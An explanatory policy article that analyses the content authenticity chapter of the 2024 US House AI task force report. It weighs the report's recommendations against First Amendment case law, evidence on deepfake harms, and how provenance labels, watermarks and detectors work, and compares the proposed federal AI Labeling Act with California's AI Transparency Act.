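# Content authenticity in the 2024 report of the US House task force on AI

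## What did the task force recommend?

Content authenticity is the problem of telling whether a picture, recording or piece of writing is what it appears to be, and where it came from. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound and video on request, has made convincing fakes easier to make. On 17 December 2024, a task force of 24 members of the US House of Representatives published the *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which has a chapter on the subject. The task force advised Congress to use several tools rather than rely on one, to aim its laws at harms that demonstrably occur, and to clarify the responsibilities of the companies that build AI systems, the people who make content and the platforms that carry it. The recommendations are not legally binding.

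### The task force and its mandate

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members from committees whose work involves AI, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who majored in computer science, as co-chair.

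The two leaders asked the members to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI and to consider what "guardrails" might be appropriate against current and emerging threats. The members were to produce a report in consultation with the committees that have jurisdiction over each subject. Their task did not include writing bills, as GZERO Media noted in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*.

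That arrangement is common in the House. Walter Oleszek of the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote in *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (1999) that party leaders typically create these informal bodies and find them useful for problems that do not fall neatly within one committee's boundaries. They lack formal power, however. According to *House Practice*, the US Government Publishing Office's guide to procedure, task forces inside committees have no authority under the standing rules unless the House formally establishes them. The AI task force sat outside the committees, but it also depended on them to turn its recommendations into law.

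AI fits Oleszek's description of an awkward subject well. The task force's 24 members came from 20 House committees and heard from more than 100 experts, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). They met 25 times in 2024. Their 273-page report has 66 key findings and 85 recommendations across 15 subject areas, from agriculture to national security, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Content authenticity is one of those areas.

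The members adopted the recommendations unanimously, the Washington news outlet NOTUS reported in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. But Obernolte said at the press conference that the report would be effective only if future Congresses acted on some of it. Lieu called it "only the first step" in the release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

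The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, according to Kudrin and colleagues, so it did not go on to push for its recommendations. Obernolte and Ami Bera, a Democratic member, both wanted House leaders to turn it into some form of select committee, which would have had firmer standing. In June 2025 another member, Don Beyer, still did not know whether a second task force would follow, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). By April 2026 Lieu's office was describing Lieu and Obernolte as the task force's "former heads".

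### The vocabulary

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made or altered, wholly or partly, with digital tools, including AI. A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or audio clip, made or altered with AI, that people take for a faithful recording.

The remaining terms describe ways to show where content came from. Provenance is the origin of a piece of content and the history of its edits. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal placed in the content itself to show its source. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as its creator, date and editing tool. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open technical standard for attaching cryptographically signed provenance records to content. The signature lets software detect whether anyone has tampered with the record since it was signed.

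The task force's own definition of synthetic content is very broad. Kudrin and colleagues quote it as material "altered or created using any audio, video, image creation, or editing tool". Read literally, that covers a holiday photograph brightened on a phone as well as a forged video of a candidate conceding an election. A law that imposed duties on all synthetic content in this sense would apply to most of the pictures that people post online. Because the definition doesn't separate harmful content from harmless content, the recommendations have to.

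### What the task force found

Four key findings support the chapter's recommendations. According to Kudrin and colleagues' summary, the task force started from the premise that synthetic content brings opportunities as well as threats. The threats include nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, along with child sexual abuse material, fraud, copyright infringement, political interference and a general mistrust of the media. The task force weighed these threats against the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits how far Congress may restrict what people publish.

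The harms on the list differ enough to give some reason to doubt that any one measure could cover them all. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image is an identifiable victim with an identifiable injury. A remedy suited to that harm may be useless against mistrust of the media, which has no single victim and cannot easily be traced to a particular fake.

The task force called for combining technical tools with media literacy, the public's ability to judge what it sees and hears. It did not propose an all-encompassing solution. It also said that creators, distributors and consumers of media would all have to take part. For example, a provenance record does little good if the creator never attaches it, the platform removes it, or the viewer does not know what it means.

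NOTUS reported that the task force recommended a national identity verification system to counter deepfakes. Bill Foster, a Democratic member, argued for one at the press conference, citing a similar plan in the European Union and between $60 billion and $120 billion in fraud during the Covid pandemic, much of it identity fraud. Such a system would let people prove who they are to a bank or on a video call, but unlike a watermark, it would reveal nothing about whether a clip circulating online is genuine. The chapter's six headline recommendations do not include building such a system, so NOTUS's description makes the proposal sound more central than it was.

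### The six recommendations

In paraphrase, the task force advised Congress to:

1. take a risk-based, multipronged approach to synthetic content;
2. support technical solutions for authenticating content;
3. concentrate on demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones;
4. identify the responsibilities of AI developers, content producers and content distributors;
5. examine existing law on harmful synthetic content;
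6. make sure that victims have the tools they need.

Most of the recommendations are mildly worded. Congress could support a technology by paying for research into watermarks, or for work on common standards, without requiring any company to use them. Examining existing law means checking whether statutes on fraud, harassment or defamation already cover a given abuse before writing a new one. A committee could do that and conclude that nothing needs to change.

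The preference for demonstrable harms carries more force because it gives members a reason to reject a bill. Demonstrable harms are those already shown to occur, as opposed to speculative harms that people fear. The task force gave no formal test for telling them apart, so it is unclear how many cases, or what kind of evidence, would make a speculative harm demonstrable. Kudrin and colleagues read the advice partly as a caution to policymakers working amid public alarm.

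The task force said that Congress "should examine legislation that helps create or identify" the responsibilities of AI developers, content producers and content distributors. An AI developer builds or provides the system that generates content. A content producer makes or edits content, with or without AI. A content distributor, in practice usually an online platform, carries content to an audience. If someone uses a company's image generator to fake a photograph of a mayor taking a bribe and posts it on a social network, the company is the developer, the person is the producer and the network is the distributor. The task force did not decide which of them should label the picture, remove it or pay damages to the mayor.

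Even the words "create or identify" leave a wide choice. A law could create a new responsibility, such as a duty on the developer to watermark every image its system generates, or it might only spell out what the person who posted the picture already owes the mayor under defamation law. Members who wanted several new duties and members who wanted none could both accept that wording, which may help explain the unanimous vote.

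The task force's support for disclosure, which means telling an audience that AI made or altered what they are looking at, is weaker still. It says only that these responsibilities "may include" disclosure, so a statute could divide duties among the three groups without mentioning labels and still follow the advice. The task force did not call for mandatory AI labels.

This recommendation differs slightly from the reasoning behind it. The task force counted consumers among those whose participation was necessary, but its recommendation gives them no role and adds AI developers. The difference is sensible enough, because Congress can regulate a company that sells an image generator but can hardly impose a legal duty on viewers to be sceptical.

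Some of the advice on deepfakes is in other chapters of the report. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force suggested in the chapter on intellectual property that individuals be allowed to protect their "identity-based rights". This is relevant to digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. Another chapter covers preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The task force described several ways Congress could override state AI laws but left the choice open, and it recommended a study of the federal and state rules.

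### What "risk-based" can mean

The task force did not define "risk-based" in the content authenticity chapter or rank uses of synthetic content by how dangerous they are. The best guide to the phrase is the report's general preference for incremental regulation, sector by sector. At an event that the Ripon Society described in *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), Obernolte said the risks of AI are "highly contextual", because something unacceptably risky in a medical device might be benign in a video game. On this reasoning, agencies that already oversee medicine, finance or transport should regulate AI within their own fields. Obernolte contrasted this with the European Union's approach, which the task force thought wrong.

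The contrast is a little confusing because the EU also calls its approach risk-based. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a single statute that sorts uses of AI into tiers and places heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. In July 2026, Obernolte and a Republican colleague, Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models that also uses tiers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the system that the bill would create as "risk-based". The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer, so you can't tell much about what a law would look like from the phrase alone.

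The other recommendations make its meaning in this chapter fairly clear, though. The legal response should depend on the harm that a particular use of synthetic content causes, and Congress should start with existing laws. The same software may clone a voice for a parody song or for a scam call begging a grandmother for bail money. On this reading, the law should address the call but not the song. The task force's treatment of open AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is consistent with this reading. It acknowledged that such models can worsen existing harms, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but it did not conclude that restrictions on them were appropriate and left open the possibility of imposing them later.

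Sector-by-sector regulation is an imperfect fit for content authenticity. A medical device belongs to a sector with its own regulator, but no sector covers a fake intimate image that a teenager makes of a classmate, or a forged photograph that passes through five platforms in an afternoon. Obernolte's principle explains why the context of a fake should matter, but not who should act when the context is simply the internet.

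### What the chapter leaves out

The chapter contains no bill text, deadlines or proposed penalty amounts, and it names no agency to enforce the responsibilities that Congress might identify. It does not specify what platforms should change, and victims could not rely on it in court.

Some of this follows from the mandate, since the leaders had asked for a report and left legislation to the committees. Obernolte told the Ripon Society audience that the members had written it as "a checklist for future congresses", and that nearly every policy committee would have to act. On that view, bill text from the task force would have intruded on other members' responsibilities. Politics probably also played a part. NOTUS noted that the most conservative Republicans had long distrusted government efforts to reduce misinformation, and a chapter that named an enforcer might have lost the support of some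 of the twelve Republicans on the task force.

Critics had faulted an earlier Senate document, the AI policy roadmap of May 2024, for lacking specific calls to action. Kudrin and colleagues present the House report as going further, and it does cover more topics. The advance is smaller in the content authenticity chapter, where it is hard to tell when a recommendation has been carried out. A committee could satisfy an instruction to "examine legislation" by holding one hearing. Sixteen months later, in April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu produced a bill that combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, including stronger legal remedies for deepfake victims and higher penalties for AI-enabled fraud and impersonation.

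## Why target demonstrable harms?

The task force prefers to target demonstrable harms because of how it reads the First Amendment. Most synthetic content, as the task force broadly defines it, is lawful speech. A fake picture can do damage, but it does not lose constitutional protection just because it is fake. The task force also said that manipulating an image with AI is "not inherently more problematic" than doing it with older editing software. It concluded that Congress should write narrow laws against particular harmful uses rather than against fakery in general.

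The comparison with older software is the weakest step in the task force's argument. Long before AI, a skilled retoucher could put one person's head on another's body, and the victim suffered much the same injury, but few people had the skill or patience to do it. By 2023, anyone with one clear photograph of a face could make a minute-long pornographic deepfake in under 25 minutes for free, according to research that Euronews (2023) reported. The word "inherently" keeps the task force's claim defensible, because a single image may be no worse for having been made with AI. But far more people can now make one, which is a good reason to act quickly against harmful uses, though it does not show that harmless uses need regulating too.

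### What *Alvarez* protects

To support its reasoning, the task force cited a Supreme Court case about a man who lied about receiving a medal. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never received the medal, and the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made that lie a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, but the six justices did not agree on the reason.

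Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), said that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. The government may restrict speech because of its content only in a few traditional categories, including fraud, defamation, child pornography, true threats and speech that forms part of a crime. The Court had called falsehoods worthless in earlier cases, but those all involved some further legal injury, such as a damaged reputation. The Stolen Valor Act, the law at issue in *Alvarez*, targeted "falsity and nothing more" and applied equally to lies told at a public meeting or whispered at home.

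The government argued that, as a matter of common sense, false claims dilute the value of military medals. Kennedy accepted that protecting the medal was a legitimate aim but required a "direct causal link" between the restriction and the injury, and found no evidence that the public thought less of medals because of liars like Alvarez. He also pointed to milder remedies, since people had already ridiculed Alvarez online and a searchable database of recipients would let anyone check a claim.

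Much of this reasoning also applies to synthetic content. If Congress banned deepfakes on the ground that they erode public trust, a court could ask for the evidence that was missing in *Alvarez*. Provenance records resemble the database because they help people check content without prohibiting any of it.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, voted with Kennedy's group but applied a more flexible test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits. Breyer observed that laws against lying nearly always have built-in limits. Fraud law typically requires that the victim relied on the lie and suffered an actual injury. Other laws apply only in settings where harm is especially likely, and Breyer suggested that Congress could rewrite the Stolen Valor Act with either kind of limit. Under this approach, a legislature could sometimes act on a well-founded prediction of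 harm. The task force's wording may therefore be stricter than the Constitution requires, and its preference for harms already shown to occur is partly a policy choice.

Congress responded in 2013 with a new Stolen Valor Act that covers only people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, an entry in the *First Amendment Encyclopedia*. Alvarez's boast about a medal would presumably be legal under the new act, because it seems to have gained him nothing.

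However, the case is an imperfect guide to deepfakes. Alvarez lied about himself, but a deepfake usually depicts somebody else, so there is often a victim with a legal claim. The decision left the law of fraud and defamation intact. It also offers little guidance on sexual images, which can injure the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake.

### Intimate images and child abuse material

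The task force reported that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. Both numbers come from a 2023 study by Security Hero, a cybersecurity firm, which counted 95,820 videos after examining 85 dedicated channels and more than 100 websites linked to deepfakes. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, traced the numbers to that study when local politicians quoted them in a debate. In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch deepfake detection company, counted 14,678 videos and classed 96% of them as pornographic.

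The two results are not fully independent, because the companies used similar methods. They searched deepfake forums and websites and some of the most popular pornography sites. Such a search will find a lot of pornography but may miss a parody on an ordinary social media account. It also leaves out still images and audio. The 98% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what people use synthetic content for, and it is now three years old. The 99% figure is more reliable, because pornography sites are a sensible place to find out whom deepfake pornography depicts. That may be enough for the task force's purposes, since tens of thousands of these videos existed and nearly all the people in them were women.

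The counts are less informative about ordinary victims. In the 2019 study, 99% of the targets on deepfake pornography sites were female entertainers, according to a summary that FactCheckNI quotes from the *International AI Safety Report*. Such a count would miss pictures that pupils pass around a school. A February 2026 study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL provides better evidence on those. According to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25. The study relies on what children disclosed, so it misses those who did not know about the images or did not want to mention them.

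The task force also raised AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, receives reports of such material from online companies through its CyberTipline. It received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). It is much harder to establish how many involve AI-made images. NCMEC's *Generative AI* warns that a report can be connected with AI without involving an AI-made image, and more than 200,000 AI-related reports lacked enough information to show how anyone had used the technology.

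The files themselves are firmer evidence. NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos submitted between January 2023 and December 2025 as AI-generated. The companies had marked only about 11,000 of them, or one in fourteen, as AI-generated, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023.

The law is also more complicated than Kennedy's list of unprotected categories suggests. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because no real child was abused to make them. Obscenity law can still cover such images, and the ruling left in place a separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children. So even for sexual images of children, the law treats fakes differently depending on whom they harm.

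### Fraud

For voice cloning, the task force relied on two individual cases. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the parent company's chief executive. The story came from the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, which publicised it to raise awareness (Fortune, 2019). In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a Senate subcommittee that she had heard her daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. Both accounts are credible, but neither the insurer's description nor a frightened parent's recognition of a voice is forensic proof of cloning, and two cases cannot show how common the crime is.

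The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began to track AI as a separate factor in its figures for 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses reported to the center that year. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, accounted for just over $5 million.

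These numbers are rough. The FBI counts a case only if the person complaining mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never realised that a voice or an endorsement was fake, and it may include some who wrongly blamed AI. The total also covers chatbots that write messages for romance scammers, as well as deepfakes. Still, calls like the one DeStefano described, which make the most memorable testimony, account for less than 1% of the reported losses. Fake celebrity endorsements of investments are less frightening but probably cost victims far more money.

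### Elections and public trust

The task force was more cautious about the integrity of information, and said the true impact of synthetic content on it was unknown. Research on the 2024 elections supports that caution. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but also found too little data on how such content affects voters.

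Neither work shows that election deepfakes are harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan studied what people made and why, not how it affected votes. An effect too small for researchers to detect could still decide an election with a margin of a few thousand votes. These studies also describe the tools of 2024, and video generators have improved a great deal since.

### Three cases

The ransom call is the easiest case. The caller uses a false statement to extract money, so the speech is part of a crime and *Alvarez* does not protect it. The harm is well documented and occurs even if the victim doesn't pay, because the threat itself is terrifying. Extortion and fraud laws already cover most of this conduct. Congress might raise the penalties, but the practical difficulty is finding a caller who may be in another country.

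Suppose a student makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it to friends, saying openly that an app made it. Fraud law does not apply because the student has not lied, and defamation law is a poor fit if nobody believes the picture is real. The classmate has still lost control over a sexual image of their own body, in front of people they see every day. The demonstrable-harm approach works well here because it focuses on that injury rather than on whether anyone was fooled. It supports a new law where existing ones leave a gap, and Congress has since passed one on such images.

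A satirical video of a candidate should be legally protected. Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, but even he assumed in his *Alvarez* dissent that it did not cover satire or parody. If a stranger removes the caption and reposts the clip as real the night before the vote, however, it may mislead thousands of people. The candidate may have a defamation claim if the stranger knows the clip is false and it damages the candidate's reputation, but a court will not hear the claim before the polls open.

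A criminal law against such clips would be risky too. Breyer noted that political lies are more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because a prosecution could itself change an election's outcome or be used to silence opponents. A narrower law would be easier to defend. For example, it could treat faking a recording of an election official announcing the wrong polling date much like impersonating a government officer. Kennedy distinguished impersonation laws from the Stolen Valor Act because they protect the integrity of government processes.

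### The objection to waiting

The task force's emphasis on real harms appealed to groups that often disagree about regulation. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, praised it for recognising that legislators should address "real, not speculative, harms" with a wide range of tailored tools. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, welcomed the same priority in Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024).

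Others thought the task force was too willing to wait. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Iyer and Hendrix that the task force's approach of dealing with harms after they occur would let preventable ones persist, as happened with social media. She was criticising the report's approach to AI safety in general, and she supported its focus on AI-generated child abuse material. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights spoke more directly about content authenticity, asking for specific measures against AI-generated disinformation that undermines the right to vote.

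The objection is most persuasive for diffuse harms, such as mistrust of the media and the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss as fake. A general loss of trust may be difficult to reverse by the time anyone can demonstrate it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, provides some experimental evidence for the effect. The researchers showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politicians. False claims that a story was misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report. The claims largely failed when the evidence was a video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. These findings are more reassuring than the usual fears, but the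 experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and voters may since have become readier to doubt what they see.

The best reply to the objection is that a ban on deepfakes would not do much about the liar's dividend. A politician can call a genuine recording fake without making a deepfake. That claim is a lie about himself, like Alvarez's, and the First Amendment probably protects it unless it amounts to fraud, perjury or some other recognised wrong. A way to prove that the recording is genuine would be more useful, and Congress can support that technology without first showing how much harm the lies have done. The demand for demonstrable harm makes most sense as a condition for punishing or restricting speech, and is a much less convincing reason to delay research.

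But someone has to collect the evidence, and a harm can remain "speculative" simply because no one has counted it. The FBI published no separate total for AI-related fraud until its 2025 figures, and the companies reporting to NCMEC failed to flag most of the AI-generated files that its staff identified. In the longer comment that Iyer and Hendrix published, the ACLU's Cody Venzke supported a proposal from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration for the government to build the capacity to monitor AI harms, including those to elections. Without something like this, Congress could wait indefinitely for evidence because no one is responsible for collecting it.

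## Who should be responsible for showing where content came from?

The task force thought that developers, producers and platforms would have to share this work, because no authentication tool is reliable on its own or works if only one party cooperates. We can see why by following one fake, the photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, from the software that generates it to the people who see it.

### How a label gets lost

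If the image generator follows the C2PA standard, it writes a short record of which system made the picture and when. It then computes a hash, a string of characters derived from the picture that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the record and the hash with the company's secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the company signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since. The record is hard to forge, but it is only attached to the picture, so it is easily lost. Deleting it leaves an ordinary image file with nothing visibly wrong.

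The generator can also add an invisible watermark by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that a detector recognises. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive when the metadata does not. But it holds much less information than metadata, and often only the company's own detector can read it. For example, in November 2025 Google began letting people ask its Gemini app whether an image has Google's watermark, but a negative answer doesn't rule out that another company's generator made the image.

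The person faking the scandal then crops the picture in an editing program. If the program supports C2PA, it adds a signed entry describing the edit. An older program may save a new file without the record. The program's maker could fix that, but it can't stop someone from taking a screenshot, which also has no record.

The social network then makes a smaller copy of the picture so that the page loads quickly, and usually discards the metadata. Platforms have a decent reason to do this, since a phone photo's metadata can reveal where somebody lives. However, a platform could read the provenance record first, keep the harmless parts and show viewers a label.

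The task force reported that platforms usually strip metadata, and later tests suggest they have been slow to change. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in its audit. Several of these companies had publicly backed the C2PA standard, so a company's support is weak evidence that its users will see labels.

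Even a label that reaches the viewer may not have the intended effect. The task force cited *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), in which Kevin Feng and colleagues tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain reacted to provenance details on social media images. The details often made people doubt deceptive images, especially when they showed that an image combined several pictures. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest images, confusing the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. This unflattering result is more credible because some of the researchers worked at Adobe, a founder of the C2PA.

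### How well watermarks and detectors work

The task force based its claim that people can remove watermarks on Xuandong Zhao and colleagues' *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). The researchers slightly altered a watermarked image and had a generative model rebuild it. The result looked much the same, but the watermark was largely gone. The technique succeeded more than 90% of the time against one watermark that older methods had almost always failed to remove. The researchers suggested that watermarks that change a picture's content, rather than its fine detail, might hold up better.

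That hope has since weakened. *UnMarker* (2025), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, described an attack that also worked on the sturdier kind of watermark. After the attack, even the best scheme they tested recognised only 43% of the images it had marked. Most people who repost a picture won't attack its watermark, so watermarks can still identify a lot of the AI content that people share casually, but they are poor protection against someone who has planned a fraud.

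Detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation in the content itself, so they don't require help from whoever made it. The task force reported that their accuracy ranged from 20% to 98%, a figure it took from a vendor's blog. A range that wide mostly shows that accuracy depends on the detector and the test. The figure also predates the current generators, so it is weak evidence of how accurate detectors are in 2026.

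Even accuracy at the top of that range would cause problems on a large platform. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were fake, a detector that classified both real and fake pictures correctly 98% of the time would catch 98 of the fakes but also flag 198 of the 9,900 real photographs. About two-thirds of the flagged photographs would therefore be real. A journalist might find such a tool useful as a first check, but a platform that automatically deleted whatever it flagged would mostly delete real photographs.

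### Two hard cases

An open-weight, or downloadable, model runs on the user's own computer. Its developer may include a watermarking step, but the user can change the software, and the developer may never find out. If the mayor's picture came from a model modified this way, it would reach the platform with no record or watermark to preserve, and the platform would have to rely on a detector or ordinary reporting.

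The opposite case is a genuine photograph of the mayor accepting a bribe, which a witness took on an old phone. It has no provenance record either, so a viewer who has learned to distrust unlabelled images would wrongly doubt it, and the mayor would benefit. A missing label shouldn't count as evidence in either direction, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest that people may treat it as evidence anyway.

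This is a good argument for the task force's suggestion of authenticating genuine content instead of trying to mark every fake. A forger wants to remove a label that exposes the forgery, while a news photographer wants people to see where a picture came from and will try to keep the record intact. Some cameras and phones can now sign pictures as they take them. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, does so by default.

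Signing has its own limits, though. A signature doesn't show whether the camera photographed a real scene or a screen, or whether the picture's caption is true. The signing system can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its image-authentication service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that shouldn't have qualified.

The task force also argued cautiously for digital identity systems like the one Bill Foster wanted, and the ACLU approved of its caution. These systems could help a bank check a caller with a cloned voice, but they are much less useful for the witness, who may want people to believe the photograph without the mayor learning who took it. A provenance record can show that a particular kind of camera took a picture without naming the photographer, so lawmakers should treat how a picture was made and who made it as separate questions.

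### What the federal bills would require

Members of Congress had begun to divide these duties before the task force reported. In November 2023, senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Its provenance section directed the Commerce Department to support research into standards for showing the origin of content made by people or by AI systems. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill in July 2024.

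Anna Eshoo and Neal Dunn, who served on the task force, went further in March 2024 with the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. Their House bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work on standards and required AI developers to put machine-readable disclosures in generated images, video and audio. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

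The fullest federal proposal since then is the US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*. Democrat Brian Schatz introduced it on 24 June 2026 with fellow Democrat Mark Warner and Republican John Curtis. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Under the bill, AI developers would have to embed a clear visible label in the content, along with a machine-readable record of the system, its version, and the date and time. The record would not have to identify the user. Developers would also have to ensure that users and platforms could detect the content, using either a widely available tool or one the developer supplied.

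The bill would require large platforms to display a label whenever content arrives with a machine-readable record, and would bar them from removing that record, even when they pass the content to another platform. It would cover search engines, social networks and similar services with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or annual revenue above $1.5 billion. If the picture of the mayor arrived without a record, the bill would not require the platform to work out that it is fake.

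The bill covers a much narrower range of content than the task force's definition of synthetic content. It applies only when AI has materially changed the meaning of an image, video or recording and a reasonable person would be likely to think that AI did not generate it. A brightened holiday photograph and an obvious cartoon are therefore exempt. This limit is sensible, but the generator has to apply it automatically, before anyone has seen the picture or its caption. A cautious company would probably label anything that looked realistic.

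The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce these duties as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. It could exempt trivial content and approve technical standards, and a company that followed those standards would count as complying. NIST would convene a working group, which would have a year to draft standards. The group would also advise on how platforms could combat the liar's dividend, including by keeping real content from being mislabeled as AI-generated.

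A House bill from April 2026 would set a slower timetable. According to S&P Global, the FTC would have two years after enactment to write the rules, and the disclosure requirements would begin 90 days after those rules took effect. Companies would have time to prepare, but video generators may have changed greatly by then.

### California's changing law

California has imposed duties of this kind and already amended them. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, originally covered developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The Act required them to put a hidden record in the images, video and audio their systems made, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

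The visible-label option lasted less than two months. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, an amendment that removed it with immediate effect. The amendment also dropped the user threshold, so the act now applies to any developer whose generative system is publicly accessible in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. In the text of SB 1000 on CalMatters (2026), the legislature reasons that conflicts between visible and hidden information damage trust. Schatz's bill would require the visible label that California removed from its act.

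The hidden record must state the developer, the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or only altered it. The developer can store these details on a permanent website and put only a link in the file, which would suit watermarks because they can hold little information. The duty does not apply to cropping, resizing or changes in brightness.

The law also requires the record to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Zhao, Kassis and their colleagues describe attacks that suggest few current watermarks would meet that standard if courts read it strictly. But the duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and a court may have to decide whether this allows a developer to use a weak watermark or requires the strongest one available.

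The governor signed new rules for platforms on the same day, after the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-made or camera-made, and let them inspect the data. Where technically feasible, platforms must also not knowingly strip it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), they do not have to handle data that does not fit a widely adopted standard, so they need not read every company's private watermark.

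The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a measure "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which seems to refer to this law. That wording makes the law sound broader than it is. The ban covers large platforms, so a person who removes a watermark at home before uploading the picture does not violate it.

Two other parts of California's law are relevant to the hard cases. Starting in January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing one that doesn't add the hidden record. Starting in January 2028, it requires makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed a record by default and let users choose whether to include it, where this is feasible and existing standards allow it. This requirement won't apply to the witness's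 old phone.

The rule for websites is the more promising of the two, because a popular download site is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous users. But a model that adds the record may stop doing so after someone downloads and modifies it. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has made such a change, it has 72 hours either to end the licence or to notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. The developer does not have to look for these changes, so it is unlikely to notify a hobbyist who downloads a model under a false name.

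The federal bill and the California law divide the main duties as follows.

| | AI Labeling Act (proposed) | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Visible label, machine-readable record and a means of detection | Hidden record and a free verification tool |
| Model download sites | No specific duty | No knowingly offering models that omit the record, from 2027 |
| Large platforms | Display labels and preserve records | Detect and display records, and not knowingly strip them, from 2027 |
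| Camera and phone makers | No specific duty | Records in new devices by default, from 2028 |
| People who make or edit content | No duty to label, but bans on some deception | No general duty to label |

### What ordinary producers would owe

Content producers are the middle group in the task force's list, but these laws require very little of them. That is probably wise for almost all of them, since someone posting a family picture shouldn't need to understand cryptographic signatures. Software can automatically attach a record of where the picture came from.

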